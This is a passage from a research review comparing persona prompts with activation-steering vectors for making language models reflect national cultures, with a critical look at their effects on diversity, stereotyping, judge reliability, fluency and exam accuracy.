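Naming the country raised the average similarity in all five models. It rose from 0.337 to 0.368 in Gemma-2-9B and from 0.301 to 0.332 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 in GPT-4o. Most of the rise came from languages other than English. In Turkish, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 0.379 to 0.439. In English, where the prompt named the United States, Gemma-2-27B's average stayed at 0.286 and GPT-4o's fell slightly.

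Similarity between stories could rise because the model repeats the same plot, or because it sets 30 different plots in Istanbul. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) studied what changes when a prompt names a nationality. They asked five models for children's stories on 125 topics for readers of 193 nationalities, and trained a classifier to recognise the nationality from the text. They then removed the words most closely tied to each nationality until the classifier could no longer tell the stories apart.

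Removing 9% to 17% of the vocabulary left stories that shared more word sequences across nationalities than the originals did, so the models seem to fill a generic story with local names, places and food. For 19 countries, mostly in the Global South, the distinguishing words were offensive on average. A writer quoted in *Fabula* (2026), a study of an AI writing assistant, asked for a Muslim character and likewise got a generic Muslim name, with nothing else added to the story.

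### Steered answers keep more of their variety

Veselovsky and colleagues also had Gemma-2-9B answer the prompts with a culture direction instead of the cue. They built each vector from questions in the local language, with and without the country named, and added it at layer 25 with a steering strength of 2. The average similarities were:

| Language | No cue | Explicit cue | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
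| Bengali | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.359 |
| English | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| French | 0.341 | 0.374 | 0.352 |
| Russian | 0.265 | 0.312 | 0.283 |
| Turkish | 0.396 | 0.434 | 0.411 |

In all five languages, the steered answers were more varied than the answers with the cue. The standard errors are below 0.01, so most of these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The English result is less certain, because another table in the paper gives 0.297 instead of 0.339 for what appears to be the same model and prompt. With that figure, steering has hardly any advantage in English.

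Low similarity is only useful if the steered answers contain as much local material as the others. A vector that did nothing would also leave the answers as varied as before. The judge's ratings help to rule this out. GPT-4o compared answers in pairs and decided which was more stereotypical and which was more faithful to the culture, with ties allowed. The scores appear to be the share of comparisons that each version won:

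| Language | Stereotyping, explicit cue | Stereotyping, steering | Faithfulness, explicit cue | Faithfulness, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.125 | 0.114 | 0.183 | 0.456 |
| English | 0.403 | 0.156 | 0.147 | 0.164 |
| French | 0.192 | 0.267 | 0.169 | 0.306 |
| Russian | 0.158 | 0.089 | 0.206 | 0.250 |
| Turkish | 0.222 | 0.103 | 0.267 | 0.200 |

Steering reduced stereotyping in every language except French and increased faithfulness in every language except Turkish. But the margins of error are wide, up to 0.10 either way, and they overlap in every language except English for stereotyping and Bengali for faithfulness. The only clear reduction in stereotyping is therefore in stereotypes about Americans.

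The two measures also need to be read together, because a story that doesn't refer to a culture can't stereotype it. This is presumably why answers with neither a cue nor a vector scored 0.011 or less for stereotyping. The steered Turkish answers scored lower than the cued ones on both measures, so they may have just been less Turkish. That doesn't explain the Bengali results, where the steered answers were much more faithful and no more stereotypical.

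Steering can also produce answers from the wrong country. When asked for a local dish, Gemma chose muhammara with the Turkish vector, describing it as Syrian, and borscht with the Russian vector, labelling it as Ukrainian. When asked for a traditional dance, the model with the Bangladeshi vector described Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in India. Other samples fit the country, such as cassoulet for France and clam chowder for the United States. The steered answers also kept the format of the default ones and filled it with local content. Bhatt and colleagues found something similar in prompted stories, so steering may preserve variety without making the plots any more local.

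### How Cultural Embeddings are built

Khanuja and colleagues report a larger advantage for steering. They represent a country with a vector they call a Cultural Embedding, built from sparse-autoencoder features. The choice of source material and the final subtraction both affect what the vector adds to a story.

The researchers started with 100 statements per country from CANDLE, a collection of cultural knowledge. Many of these are trivial, such as that Canada's flag has a maple leaf, and all of them name the country or its people. They therefore had GPT-4.1 write about 100 more per country. They told it to use only lesser-known facts and leave out the country's name, and had Gemini-2.5-Pro check the results. In Gemma-2-2B, 14% of the features selected using CANDLE alone came from the first layer, where they probably reflect little more than the country's name. With the added statements,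 that share fell to 0.17%.

For each statement, the researchers recorded the highest activation that each feature reached at any token. They then calculated the mutual information between a feature's activation A and the country label C:

I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) × log [P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c))]

This is zero if the feature is equally active for every country, and high if its activation says a lot about which country a statement describes. The researchers kept the highest-ranked features until these accounted for 10% of the total mutual information. Averaging the selected features over a country's statements gives its prototype p. The steering vector comes from the difference between the target's prototype and the average of the others:

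δ = p(target) − mean of p(other countries)

v = W_dec^T δ

W_dec is the sparse autoencoder's decoder.

The paper illustrates the prototypes with three invented features and three countries. Applying the subtraction to them gives the last row:

| | Rice | Baseball | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| United States | 0 | 4.33 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Direction for Japan | 4.67 | −2.17 | −0.83 |

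Here, some of the Japanese statements are about tea, but the British ones mention it more, so steering towards Japan makes the model less likely to mention it. With 22 countries, any single country has less effect, but the vector still represents what sets a country apart rather than what is common there. This helps if a story has to be recognisably Japanese, but it is a disadvantage if the aim is to reproduce what Japanese people usually say.

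### What the model writes without a cue

Khanuja and colleagues also used the prototypes to find which country a text resembles most. They ran Gemma-2-9B's answers through the autoencoder and compared the resulting features with each prototype. Without any cue, 33.1% of the answers were closest to the United States prototype and 26.9% to the United Kingdom prototype.

With the cue "I am from [country]", the shares fell to 19.8% and 15.5% when answers for all 22 countries were pooled. With both the cue and steering, they fell to 13.1% and 10.7%. An even split would give each country about 4.5%. On a concentration index where 0 means an even split, the score was 0.333 by default, 0.115 with the cue, 0.051 with steering and 0.045 with both.

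These figures probably exaggerate both the default and the effect of steering. The method must assign every answer to a country, even an explanation of photosynthesis, and one of the 24 prompts is about the Titanic, a British ship. Steering also adds the same features that the index measures, so the index would fall even if readers noticed no difference.

A test that doesn't use the prototypes supports the general finding. Arif and colleagues asked three other models for advice on everyday situations without naming a country. Answers matched documented customs 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the rest. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

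### Steering against "I am from Thailand"

For the main comparison, Khanuja and colleagues showed their two judges a pair of answers to the same prompt in random order. An answer won only if both judges preferred it, and a disagreement counted as a tie. On Gemma-2-9B, steering without a cue won 48% of its faithfulness comparisons against the explicit cue and lost 24%. On rarity, which measures how obscure the cultural details are, it won 53% and lost 17%. Steering combined with the cue won 55% on faithfulness and 59% on rarity against the cue alone.

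The researchers also tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with two sizes of autoencoder for each model. Steering beat the cue on both measures in most of the six combinations of model and autoencoder size. The gains were largest for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B with their smaller autoencoders. The larger autoencoders for these two models didn't fit in memory for all layers, so the researchers steered only every fourth layer, and differences between sizes may partly reflect the number of layers steered. Gemma-2-2B gained less, with 37% wins and 29% losses on rarity.

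The results also depend on the country. The table shows wins, ties and losses on faithfulness for Gemma-2-9B, out of 25 comparisons with the explicit cue:

| Country | Steering alone | Steering and cue |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 19 / 3 / 3 | |
| Australia | 17 / 6 / 2 | |
| Greece | 16 / 6 / 3 | |
| Mexico | 16 / 4 / 5 | |
| South Korea | 15 / 7 / 3 | |
| India | 15 / 5 / 5 | |
| England | 12 / 9 / 4 | |
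| United States | 10 / 9 / 6 | |
| Canada | 9 / 10 / 6 | |
| Russia | 10 / 5 / 10 | 11 / 6 / 8 |
| Egypt | 5 / 9 / 11 | 13 / 7 / 5 |
| Israel | 5 / 10 / 10 | 9 / 10 / 6 |

Khanuja and colleagues think steering helps most where the model has cultural knowledge that it doesn't use by default. Australia doesn't fit this explanation well, since an English-speaking country should already be close to the default. For Egypt and Israel, they suggest that the vector needs the country's name to anchor it, though they say the reason is unclear. Egypt's result may just be chance. If steering and the cue were equally good, a split at least as uneven as Egypt's 5 wins and 11 losses would occur about 21% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for Thailand's 19 wins and 3 losses.

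The choice of steering strength favours steering. For each country, the researchers tried four values of α and kept the smallest one that made the steered answers score higher on cultural content than the cued answers, with acceptable fluency. They didn't tune the cue, which had a single wording. They don't mention a separate set of prompts for choosing α, and if they used the same prompts to test steering against the cue, the 48% is too high.

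That wording is also weak because it only describes the user. Someone who requests a sunset hasn't asked for anything Thai, so a model can reasonably ignore the cue. Adding a little more information to the prompt can help. In the advice study by Arif and colleagues, which included situations with a documented value, such as avoiding offence, Llama-3.1-8B's advice on those situations matched the local custom 62.9% of the time when the prompt named the country and 75.9% when it also stated the value. The natural comparison for a Cultural Embedding is a prompt that asks for a text set in Thailand, with details a Thai reader would recognise and no clichés. Neither steering study tested such a prompt.

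### What the judges rewarded

On the sunset prompt, steering raised Gemma's scores by making its descriptions more Thai, but they also had less to do with the sunset. With the cue alone, Gemma described palm trees, waves and tropical flowers, and scored 3 out of 10 for faithfulness and 2 for rarity. With steering alone, it described smoke from offerings, decorated fishing boats and processions, and scored 7 and 6. With both, it described villagers offering sticky rice and lotus flowers while monks chanted, and scored 8 and 6.

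The Egyptian example is more worrying because the more stereotyped story scored higher for faithfulness. With the cue alone, the story was about a boy named Youssef whose grandfather had given him a kite, and it scored 5. With steering added, the kite had hieroglyphs and an image of the god Horus, and the narrator was called Ka-Ra. That version scored 6, although Youssef is a far more likely name for an Egyptian today. Similarly, among the reviews of an imaginary gadget for an Indian user, the one about a divine flute "from the house of Lord Krishna" scored highest for faithfulness, ahead of one about a machine that brews chai.

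These examples suggest that the judges reward the amount of cultural content, including outdated or out-of-place content, but they can't show how often this happens. Khanuja and colleagues warn that excessive steering could produce caricatures, which their pairwise test wouldn't reliably detect because it has no separate score for stereotyping.

Rarity is an even poorer measure of whether a model represents a population, because the highest scores are for "insider knowledge". Suppose that 70% of people in a country eat rice for breakfast and 2% eat a regional soup. A faithful simulation of 100 people would mention the soup about twice, but one that mentioned it every time would score higher for rarity. The vectors also had an advantage, because GPT-4.1 wrote about half of their source statements under instructions to find lesser-known facts, while the cue contained no request for them. High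 rarity scores also don't imply variety, since every Thai story could contain the same obscure procession, and the study didn't measure the similarity between answers.

### How far to trust a model's judgement of a culture

Language models can judge writing well when there is something definite to check it against, such as the documented customs in the advice study by Arif and colleagues. In *CURE* (2025), three trained annotators rated 400 answers to cultural questions, and a model judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81. Many of the large disagreements were about distinctions between subgroups, and in some the model wrongly scored answers as coherent because they were long.

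The evidence for model judges is worse on tasks closer to story writing. In *DIWALI* (2025), models adapted texts to an Indian setting, and two small model judges rated the results as more culturally relevant than five human evaluators did. The humans gave the best model only 2.68 on a six-point scale. The study concludes that model judges may be unsuitable for this task. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator scored 1,238 answers. On two of the four criteria, the human averages were both 0.054, while Gemini's were 0.574 and 0.510, and agreement was barely above chance. Such a judge could give high scores to text that only sounds Igbo.

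Using two judges, as Khanuja and colleagues did, removes some random errors but not those both judges make. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) found that its judges agreed with humans about as well as humans agreed with each other, yet shared about two-thirds of their errors. Individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one. Such a judge could penalise a story about an ordinary but less familiar side of Thai life.

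Giving the judge a persona from the relevant culture may not solve this. *Jury Duty* (2026) compared model judges that handle images and text with groups of people from different cultures. The models' ratings still diverged from the human ratings when the models were given a cultural persona or examples from the group in question.

### Readers from the cultures concerned

Neither steering study asked people from the target countries to read the answers. Veselovsky and colleagues list this as a limitation and recommend a user study. No published study seems to have had such readers evaluate steered text, although researchers have begun to do this for prompted text. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) collected 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes, written by seven models for Hausa, Kikuyu, Luo, AmaXhosa and Xichangana communities. Researchers from these communities checked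 the personas before the models wrote the stories. One of the models was Llama-3.1-8B, which Khanuja and colleagues also steered, so it would be feasible to produce steered versions of the same stories.

A useful study would ask Thai readers to compare steered answers with answers to a well-written prompt, rating accuracy, stereotyping and relevance to the request separately. It would also have Thai writers answer the same 24 prompts. Their texts would show how often they mention monks when describing a sunset, and how much 30 of their kite stories differ from one another. Without these texts, we can tell that steering makes Gemma's writing more varied than the short cue does, but not whether it brings that variety closer to the variety found in Thailand.

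## Fluency, general knowledge and sensitivity to settings

A vector or prompt that makes a model answer more like Indians or Thais may also make it worse at exam questions or make its text harder to read. If two methods bring a model equally close to Indians' answers but one damages the rest of its output, the other is better. The results also depend on settings unrelated to culture, such as the layer where a vector is added or the order of the answer options.

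### Exam questions under a vector and under a prompt

Dang and colleagues tested their three models on 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of a popular collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They drew the questions evenly from culturally sensitive, culturally neutral and general-knowledge categories, and averaged the results over Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The share of correct answers was:

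| Model | Default | Basic prompt | Advanced prompt | Vector alone | First hybrid | Second hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.585 | 0.587 | 0.598 | 0.561 | 0.575 | 0.567 |
| Qwen | 0.734 | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.707 | 0.700 | 0.704 |
| Gemma | 0.608 | 0.593 | 0.562 | 0.564 | 0.536 | 0.530 |

The vector lowered accuracy in all three models, by 2.4 to 4.4 points. The advanced prompt, which describes a person with the country's typical survey answers, did not hurt Llama's accuracy but lowered Gemma's by 4.6 points, slightly more than the vector did. The largest loss was 7.8 points, for Gemma with the second hybrid. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so this loss was about a fifth of Gemma's margin over guessing.

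The table has no margins of error. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, although comparisons between methods are more precise because every method was tested on the same questions. The small changes may therefore be due to chance, but Gemma's losses with the hybrids probably aren't.

The loss from combining the prompt and the vector is roughly the sum of their separate losses. For Gemma, the separate losses sum to 9.0 points, and the first hybrid lost 7.2. The figures are 4.2 and 3.4 for Qwen, and 1.1 and 1.0 for Llama.

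The hybrids also moved the models much further on the cultural map, so it's fairer to compare the points lost with the distance moved. Averaged over the four countries, the first hybrid brought Qwen 2.6 map units closer and lowered its score by 3.4 points, while the advanced prompt brought it 0.4 units closer and lowered its score by 1.5. That is about 1.3 points lost per unit for the hybrid and 3.6 for the prompt. Gemma lost about 4 points per unit with either method. Llama lost no points with the prompt but hardly moved. These results don't support the idea that a prompt can produce the same shift with a smaller loss.

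Some of the loss may come from the model staying in character, since a model playing Aarav from India might give the answer Aarav would give even if it knows the correct one. A drop on culturally sensitive questions would also be less worrying than a drop on physics questions, but Dang and colleagues report only the overall average.

### Strength, layers and perplexity

To check whether steering made the text less fluent, Dang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds each successive token easy to predict. For a text of N tokens, where p_i is the probability that the model gave to token i, it is

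perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p_i)

If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Dang and colleagues calculated perplexity for the first 128 tokens of generated text. It stayed near the unsteered level at a steering strength (α) of 0.2 and rose at higher strengths, but they show the increase only in a chart.

Raising α above about 0.5 to 0.6 makes the text less predictable and produces almost no further movement on the cultural map. Llama was already near this limit in the first hybrid for India, Mexico and Vietnam, where α was 0.54.

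The reassuring perplexity at α = 0.2 also doesn't apply to most of the main results, because 16 of the 24 hybrid settings that Dang and colleagues tested used a higher α. They measured perplexity only for the vector on its own, so the hybrids' perplexity is unknown.

The effect of a vector also depends on the layer. Dang and colleagues tested each layer with α = 0.2 and kept four per model: layers 16 to 19 of 36 in Qwen, layers 8, 9, 11 and 12 of 28 in Llama, and layers 12 to 15 of 34 in Gemma. Gemma responded most strongly, with an effect close to 2.0 for the question about signing petitions, while most of Llama's effects were below 0.25. The unit is unclear, but the researchers may have measured the effect on the survey's own scale, since a probability can't change by more than 1.

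The best depth for steering seems to differ even between models from the same family. *YaPO* steered at layer 15 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, both proportionally deeper than the layers chosen for Gemma-3-4B. The studies used different questions and selection methods, which could also explain the difference. Dang and colleagues steered only four layers, partly because they expected steering every layer to make the text less coherent. Khanuja and colleagues steered every layer in their main configuration, but neither study reports comparing the two approaches on the same model.

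Bad text can have a low perplexity. If a model repeats the same sentence, each repetition becomes easier to predict, so the perplexity falls as the text gets worse. A fluent recipe for muhammara would have a low perplexity even if the user wanted a Turkish dish. Perplexity also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. A steered model may assign high probabilities to its own odd text, and Dang and colleagues don't specify whether they used the steered model or the original.

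*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) lists perplexity and MMLU, the English original of Global-MMLU, as the usual checks for damage, but cites several studies that found perplexity to be an unreliable measure of quality. *VISPA* (2026), which steers models towards different values, reports a perplexity of 16.05 with steering and 13.98 without, and also counts repetition and gibberish separately. One way of building the vectors produced the least gibberish and another the least repetition, a difference that a single fluency score would have hidden.

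Dang and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity and exam questions may miss damage to longer answers, instruction following and reasoning in several steps.

### When exam scores miss damaged writing

*YaPO* shows how large that damage can be. It compared two plain averages, one of activations and one of sparse features, with two trained vectors, BiPO and YaPO. The table gives the average results for Bolivia, Mexico and Spain on Gemma-2-2B. The cultural questions named the country, and a language model scored the written answers out of 10.

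| Steering | Multiple choice | Written answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 5.88 | 57.58% |
| Difference of averages | 44.5% | 2.74 | 56.98% |
| Average of sparse features | 45.3% | 5.95 | 56.99% |
| BiPO | 34.2% | 6.24 | 57.58% |
| YaPO | 46.3% | 6.21 | 57.28% |

Steering with the difference of averages improved multiple-choice accuracy by 13 points and lowered the MMLU score by only 0.6, but it more than halved the score for written answers. That score also more than halved in Portuguese, and it fell by nearly half in English and Hindi. Language accounted for at most two of the judge's ten points, so a fall of more than three points must also reflect worse facts, cultural fit or content.

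The MMLU scores come from vectors built for multiple-choice questions. The vectors used for written answers may have been different, in which case the stable MMLU scores are not evidence about them. Even if the vectors were the same, the table would show that a model can keep its MMLU score while its writing becomes incoherent.

This is a problem for Dang and colleagues' study, because they also built their vectors from plain differences of averages and tested them on choices and exam questions. But such vectors don't always harm free text. Veselovsky and colleagues used them to write stories with Gemma-2-9B, and their judge often preferred the results. In *YaPO*, however, the same kind of vector lowered the score of the same model's written Arabic answers from 5.28 to 3.74. The two studies steered different layers and built their vectors from different questions, and either difference could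 explain why the results differ.

*YaPO* also found that the plain averages were more sensitive to steering strength than the trained vectors. With both averages, multiple-choice accuracy often collapsed at strengths above 0.5, while the trained vectors still worked at 1.5 or 2. Part of this advantage comes from scale, because training already sets the vector's length and an untrained vector needs the right multiplier. Even so, training makes a user less likely to ruin the output by choosing a slightly wrong strength.

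On Gemma-2-9B, average MMLU scores stayed within 0.2 points of the 72.35% default for all four methods. The study also tested for hallucination, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests, scoring each from 1 to 4, where a 4 means a fully fabricated answer or full compliance with a harmful request. On the smaller model, the average rose from 1.65 without steering to 1.90 with the difference of averages and 1.76 with YaPO. The researchers treat higher scores as better, which makes sense only if the vectors were meant to produce these behaviours. If they were the cultural vectors, as the description suggests, the rise is an unwanted side effect.

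### Fluency after filtering

Khanuja and colleagues used fluency only as a filter when they chose the strength of their Cultural Embeddings. A strength had to beat the cue on cultural content and score at least 5 out of 10 for fluency. They tried strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and chose 0.25 for eight countries, 0.5 for 13 and 1 for Russia.

Discarding settings that fall below the fluency threshold is a sensible way to avoid gibberish, but the fluency of the remaining answers can't show that steering does no harm. Suppose the cued answers score 8 for fluency, and the steered ones score 5.5 at α = 0.5 and 3 at α = 1. The procedure would keep 0.5 and discard 1, so every remaining setting would pass the fluency test even though steering had made the text clearly worse. The threshold allows such a decline because the judges' instructions describe a score of 5 or 6 as "moderate".

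The final comparison wouldn't reveal a loss of fluency either, because the judges comparing steered answers with cued ones were asked only about faithfulness and rarity. A clumsy description of a Thai procession could therefore beat a well-written one of a sunset. To measure the loss, the researchers could publish the fluency scores for every value of α, including the rejected values, next to the scores for the cued answers.

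The selection of α also seems unstable. The chosen α should give a higher cultural score than the cue, but the steered answers for Egypt and Israel lost more direct comparisons on faithfulness than they won. The advantage in the scores may have been too small to reappear in a second round of judging, or no α may have met the conditions for those countries.

Khanuja and colleagues admit that steering is sensitive to the strength and the layers. They argue that choosing these settings is still easier than prompt engineering, because a researcher can list every strength and layer but not every possible sentence. That's a fair point in favour of steering, since with four strengths anyone can repeat the whole search and see how much the result depends on the strength.

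### How much the answer format matters

Prompting also has arbitrary settings. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether models' apparent cultural preferences stay the same after changes that shouldn't affect them. They put 180 opinion questions, for which they had human answers from 15 countries, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

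Researchers reversed the order of the answer options and, separately, changed whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an option. These format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model could thus appear to move from one country's position towards another's because the researcher had listed "very important" last instead of first.

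They also tested preferences indirectly with cover letters for technology jobs. For each of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, GPT-4o rewrote 100 letters in two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The models then said which applicant they preferred, under several conditions:

| What changed | Range of effects over six dimensions | Dimensions with p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.025 to 0.168 | 3 |
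| A scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.031 to 0.088 | 4 |
| Answering as a hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 to 0.367 | 3 |
| Giving reasons before the rating or not | 0.015 to 0.770 | 3 |

The rows with two conditions use a difference between means and those with three use a standard deviation, so the sizes aren't directly comparable. Some of these changes also aren't trivial. A person who has to give reasons may reach a different judgement, and a career coach may look for different things in a letter than a hiring manager. Reversing the answer options gives cleaner evidence, because their order shouldn't change an opinion.

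Khan and colleagues then asked the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. They divided the average distance between models and people by the average distance between the populations of different countries. The ratio was 6.14 with a prompt adapted from earlier research and 1.94 with examples and instructions that software had optimised on half of the questions. So a randomly chosen other country would have been a better stand-in for a population than the model.

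Part of that distance may come from rounding, since a country's average can fall between two options while a model has to pick one. But rounding alone can't explain the result, because on a four-point scale, a model that always picked the option nearest to the country's average would typically be off by about 0.10, less than the standard deviation between countries. The fall from 6.14 to 1.94 also shows how much testing only one handwritten prompt can understate how well prompting works.

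Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then repeated the grouping with fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the six-dimension groups barely better than chance, for both the human data and the models' answers. This matters for studies that use only two cultural axes, because a model that matches India on both may still be far from it on other values.

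### Whether the criticism reaches steering studies

In the experiment most relevant to steering, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in pairs of countries chosen from a list of 11. When forced to choose on a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some nationalities over others, but on a five-point scale it chose the neutral option for every pair.

Dang and colleagues, by contrast, removed the neutral option from their dilemmas because they thought it hid the model's real preferences. But GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities suggests that a forced choice can create a preference the model wouldn't otherwise show. Neither experiment establishes which answer reflects the model's real preference. For a simulated survey respondent, the better format is the one in which the model's answers match those of people asked the same way.

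Dang and colleagues' scoring avoids part of the problem, because it uses the probabilities of A and B, and an indifferent model can score close to 0.5. However, the score depends only on their ratio. Suppose a model gives A 2% and B 1%, and the other 97% goes to words that begin a refusal. Its score is 0.67, the same as for a model that gives A 60% and B 30%. Reporting the combined probability of A and B would show whether the model was answering the question.

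The bootstrap test in that study has a similar gap. It resamples the dilemmas, so it measures how much the result depends on which dilemmas the researchers wrote, but not how the result would change with a third option, a different scale or a request for reasons. Those changes could shift the model's default position on the map, and therefore how far a prompt or vector has to move it.

A comparison between a persona prompt and a steering vector is less sensitive to format than a claim about the model's position, because a format change that shifts both methods equally cancels out. But a change might affect them differently. For example, the model divides its attention between a persona prompt and the rest of the text, and asking the model for reasons might strengthen the prompt's effect more than the vector's. The only way to find out is to run the comparison in several formats and check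 whether the same method wins.

The criticism applies less to tests of cultural knowledge, because their questions have right answers. A user who lives in Turkey is more likely to live in Istanbul than in Chicago, and a model that stays neutral fails to give that answer. Veselovsky and colleagues also found that the prompt beat the vector with either two or five options.

### Steering outside cultural tasks

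The cultural results fit what researchers have found for steering in general, with some exceptions. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark in which models must work a given concept into their answers, found that methods acting on internal representations were still "far behind" prompting and fine-tuning. ReFT-r1, a trained method, closed part of the gap.

*AxBench* penalises steering that works only by damaging the text. It scores the concept, instruction following and fluency separately and combines them with a harmonic mean on a scale from 0 to 2, according to *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026). An answer with full marks for the concept and instruction following but 0.5 for fluency scores 1.0, whereas an ordinary average would give 1.5. Khanuja and colleagues' faithfulness and rarity scores have no such penalty, which may be one reason steering does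 better in their study.

Later work has disputed how far steering with sparse autoencoders trails other methods. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) nearly tripled the method's score on *AxBench* by choosing features according to their effect on the output, which made it competitive with other steering methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims that it can beat simple baselines. However, the researchers chose the best of 20 steering strengths for each feature, while the prompt had no settings to tune. Dang et al. and Khanuja et al. gave steering the same advantage.

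The type of task also matters. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which covered 50 behaviours, steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge. Its outputs scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting, and 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompts. Similarly, in the cultural findings, vectors changed models' responses substantially on value dilemmas but recovered only about a third of the prompt's benefit on questions about customs. The low relevance scores also resemble the earlier sunset example, in which the steered output was more about Thai boats than the sunset.

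*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* found that prompts were better than steering at adding a concept but failed at removing one, which is a possible reason to keep using steering. Simulating a French respondent may require both adding French views and removing the model's American defaults. Prompts' failure to remove concepts might explain why French personas stayed close to the American scores, though nobody has tested whether steering would remove those defaults better. The study also found that instruction-tuned models, the kind Dang and colleagues used, are hard to steer.

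Researchers can partly predict when a vector will be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors work better when the contrastive pairs point in similar directions and the positive and negative examples are easy to separate. In the invented Turkish example near the start of this report, the differences for the three pairs are (2, −1), (3, 2) and (1, 2). Their cosine similarities with the average are 0.60, 0.99 and 0.80, so the question about first names fits the vector worst. Researchers can calculate these similarities before steering a model, but the cultural studies don't report them.

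*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) attributes 30% to 90% of failures to prompts for which the model doesn't encode the concept. That explanation doesn't fit Veselovsky and colleagues' French vector, which recovered only 19% of the cue's benefit even though the model answered well when the prompt named France. Another 10% to 27% of failures occurred where small changes to the activations had large, unpredictable effects. Moving the vector to a different layer might help in such cases.

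Steering also often changes behaviours it was not meant to change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering one behaviour changed the other in 33% to 50% of the pairs it tested. One of its three models was Gemma-3-4B, which Dang and colleagues also used. In that model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while random vectors had almost no effect. The link between the two cultural axes is therefore probably one side effect among many. A vector that makes Gemma more traditional could also make it more obedient or less willing to take initiative, and neither exam questions nor perplexity would reveal that.

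## Whether the prompt and the vector act on the same internal representations

The sentence "I live in Turkey" and a Turkish steering vector can both make Gemma-2-9B choose rakı over whiskey. They may do this by changing the same part of the residual stream or different parts. If they change the same part, the vector is a compressed copy of the prompt, and a strong enough prompt should do as well as both together. Otherwise, each method may correct errors that the other leaves, which would be a reason to combine them.

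### Four tests

Two representations can be "the same" in four senses, each needing its own test: similarity, substitution, combination and removal. For national culture, researchers have run substitution and combination tests. No published study appears to have tested similarity by comparing the directions themselves, or removal by deleting a culture direction while a persona prompt was in place.

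A similarity test measures the angle between two directions a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers at each position, so the cosine of two random directions is usually within about 0.03 of zero, and a cosine of 0.2 would be far above chance. A vector made from persona prompts resembles the prompt's average effect by construction, so it would be more informative to compare that effect with a direction made without a persona, such as Dang and colleagues' value axes.

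Substitution means taking the prompt away, adding the vector and checking whether the answers stay the same. In the experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, the vector recovered between 36% and 76% of the cue's benefit, depending on the questions. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) compares an instruction such as "You are a person from Mexico" with a vector made from the same instruction. Persona adherence was 42.4% with the prompt and 28.6% with the vector in Qwen2.5-3B, 49.9% and 30.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, and 58.4% and 31.5% in Gemma-2-27B. However, the steered models scored almost exactly the same as the unsteered ones on the paper's main measure, the consistency of answers across languages, so the steering may just have been too weak.

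A combination test applies the prompt and the vector together and compares the result with each one alone. Their effects may add up, level off or work against each other, but percentages are a poor way to tell which has happened. Suppose the prompt raises the log-odds of the local answer from 0 to 2, the vector raises them from 0 to 1, and the two effects add up exactly. The prompt then raises the answer's probability from 50% to 88%, the vector raises it to 73%, and both together raise it to 95%. The joint gain is 45 points, much less than the 61 points from adding the separate gains of 38 and 23, although neither method has weakened the other.

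In *YaPO*, the effects of the cue and the trained vector are close to additive in log-odds. For the three Portuguese-speaking countries, the cue alone raised accuracy from 21.9% to 26.2%, and the vector alone raised it to 38.2%. If the effects were exactly additive, the two together would reach 43.9%, and they reached 44.0%. This is only a rough check, because it treats an average over many questions as a single question and assumes that the vector was the same with and without the cue. Dang and colleagues' hybrids also came closer to the target countries on average than either method alone, although adding the prompt mainly pushed Gemma further along the vector's path and changed Qwen's path too.

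Additive effects don't show whether the prompt and the vector act on the same internal representations, because their effects would add up until something saturates whether they push activations along the same direction or separate ones. A joint effect that levelled off well below the maximum possible score would be better evidence that they act on the same representations. Al Ghussin and colleagues gained almost nothing by adding language vectors to a prompt that named the region, but their vectors may have been too weak to show saturation.

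A removal test leaves the prompt in place and deletes the culture direction from the residual stream. If u is that direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

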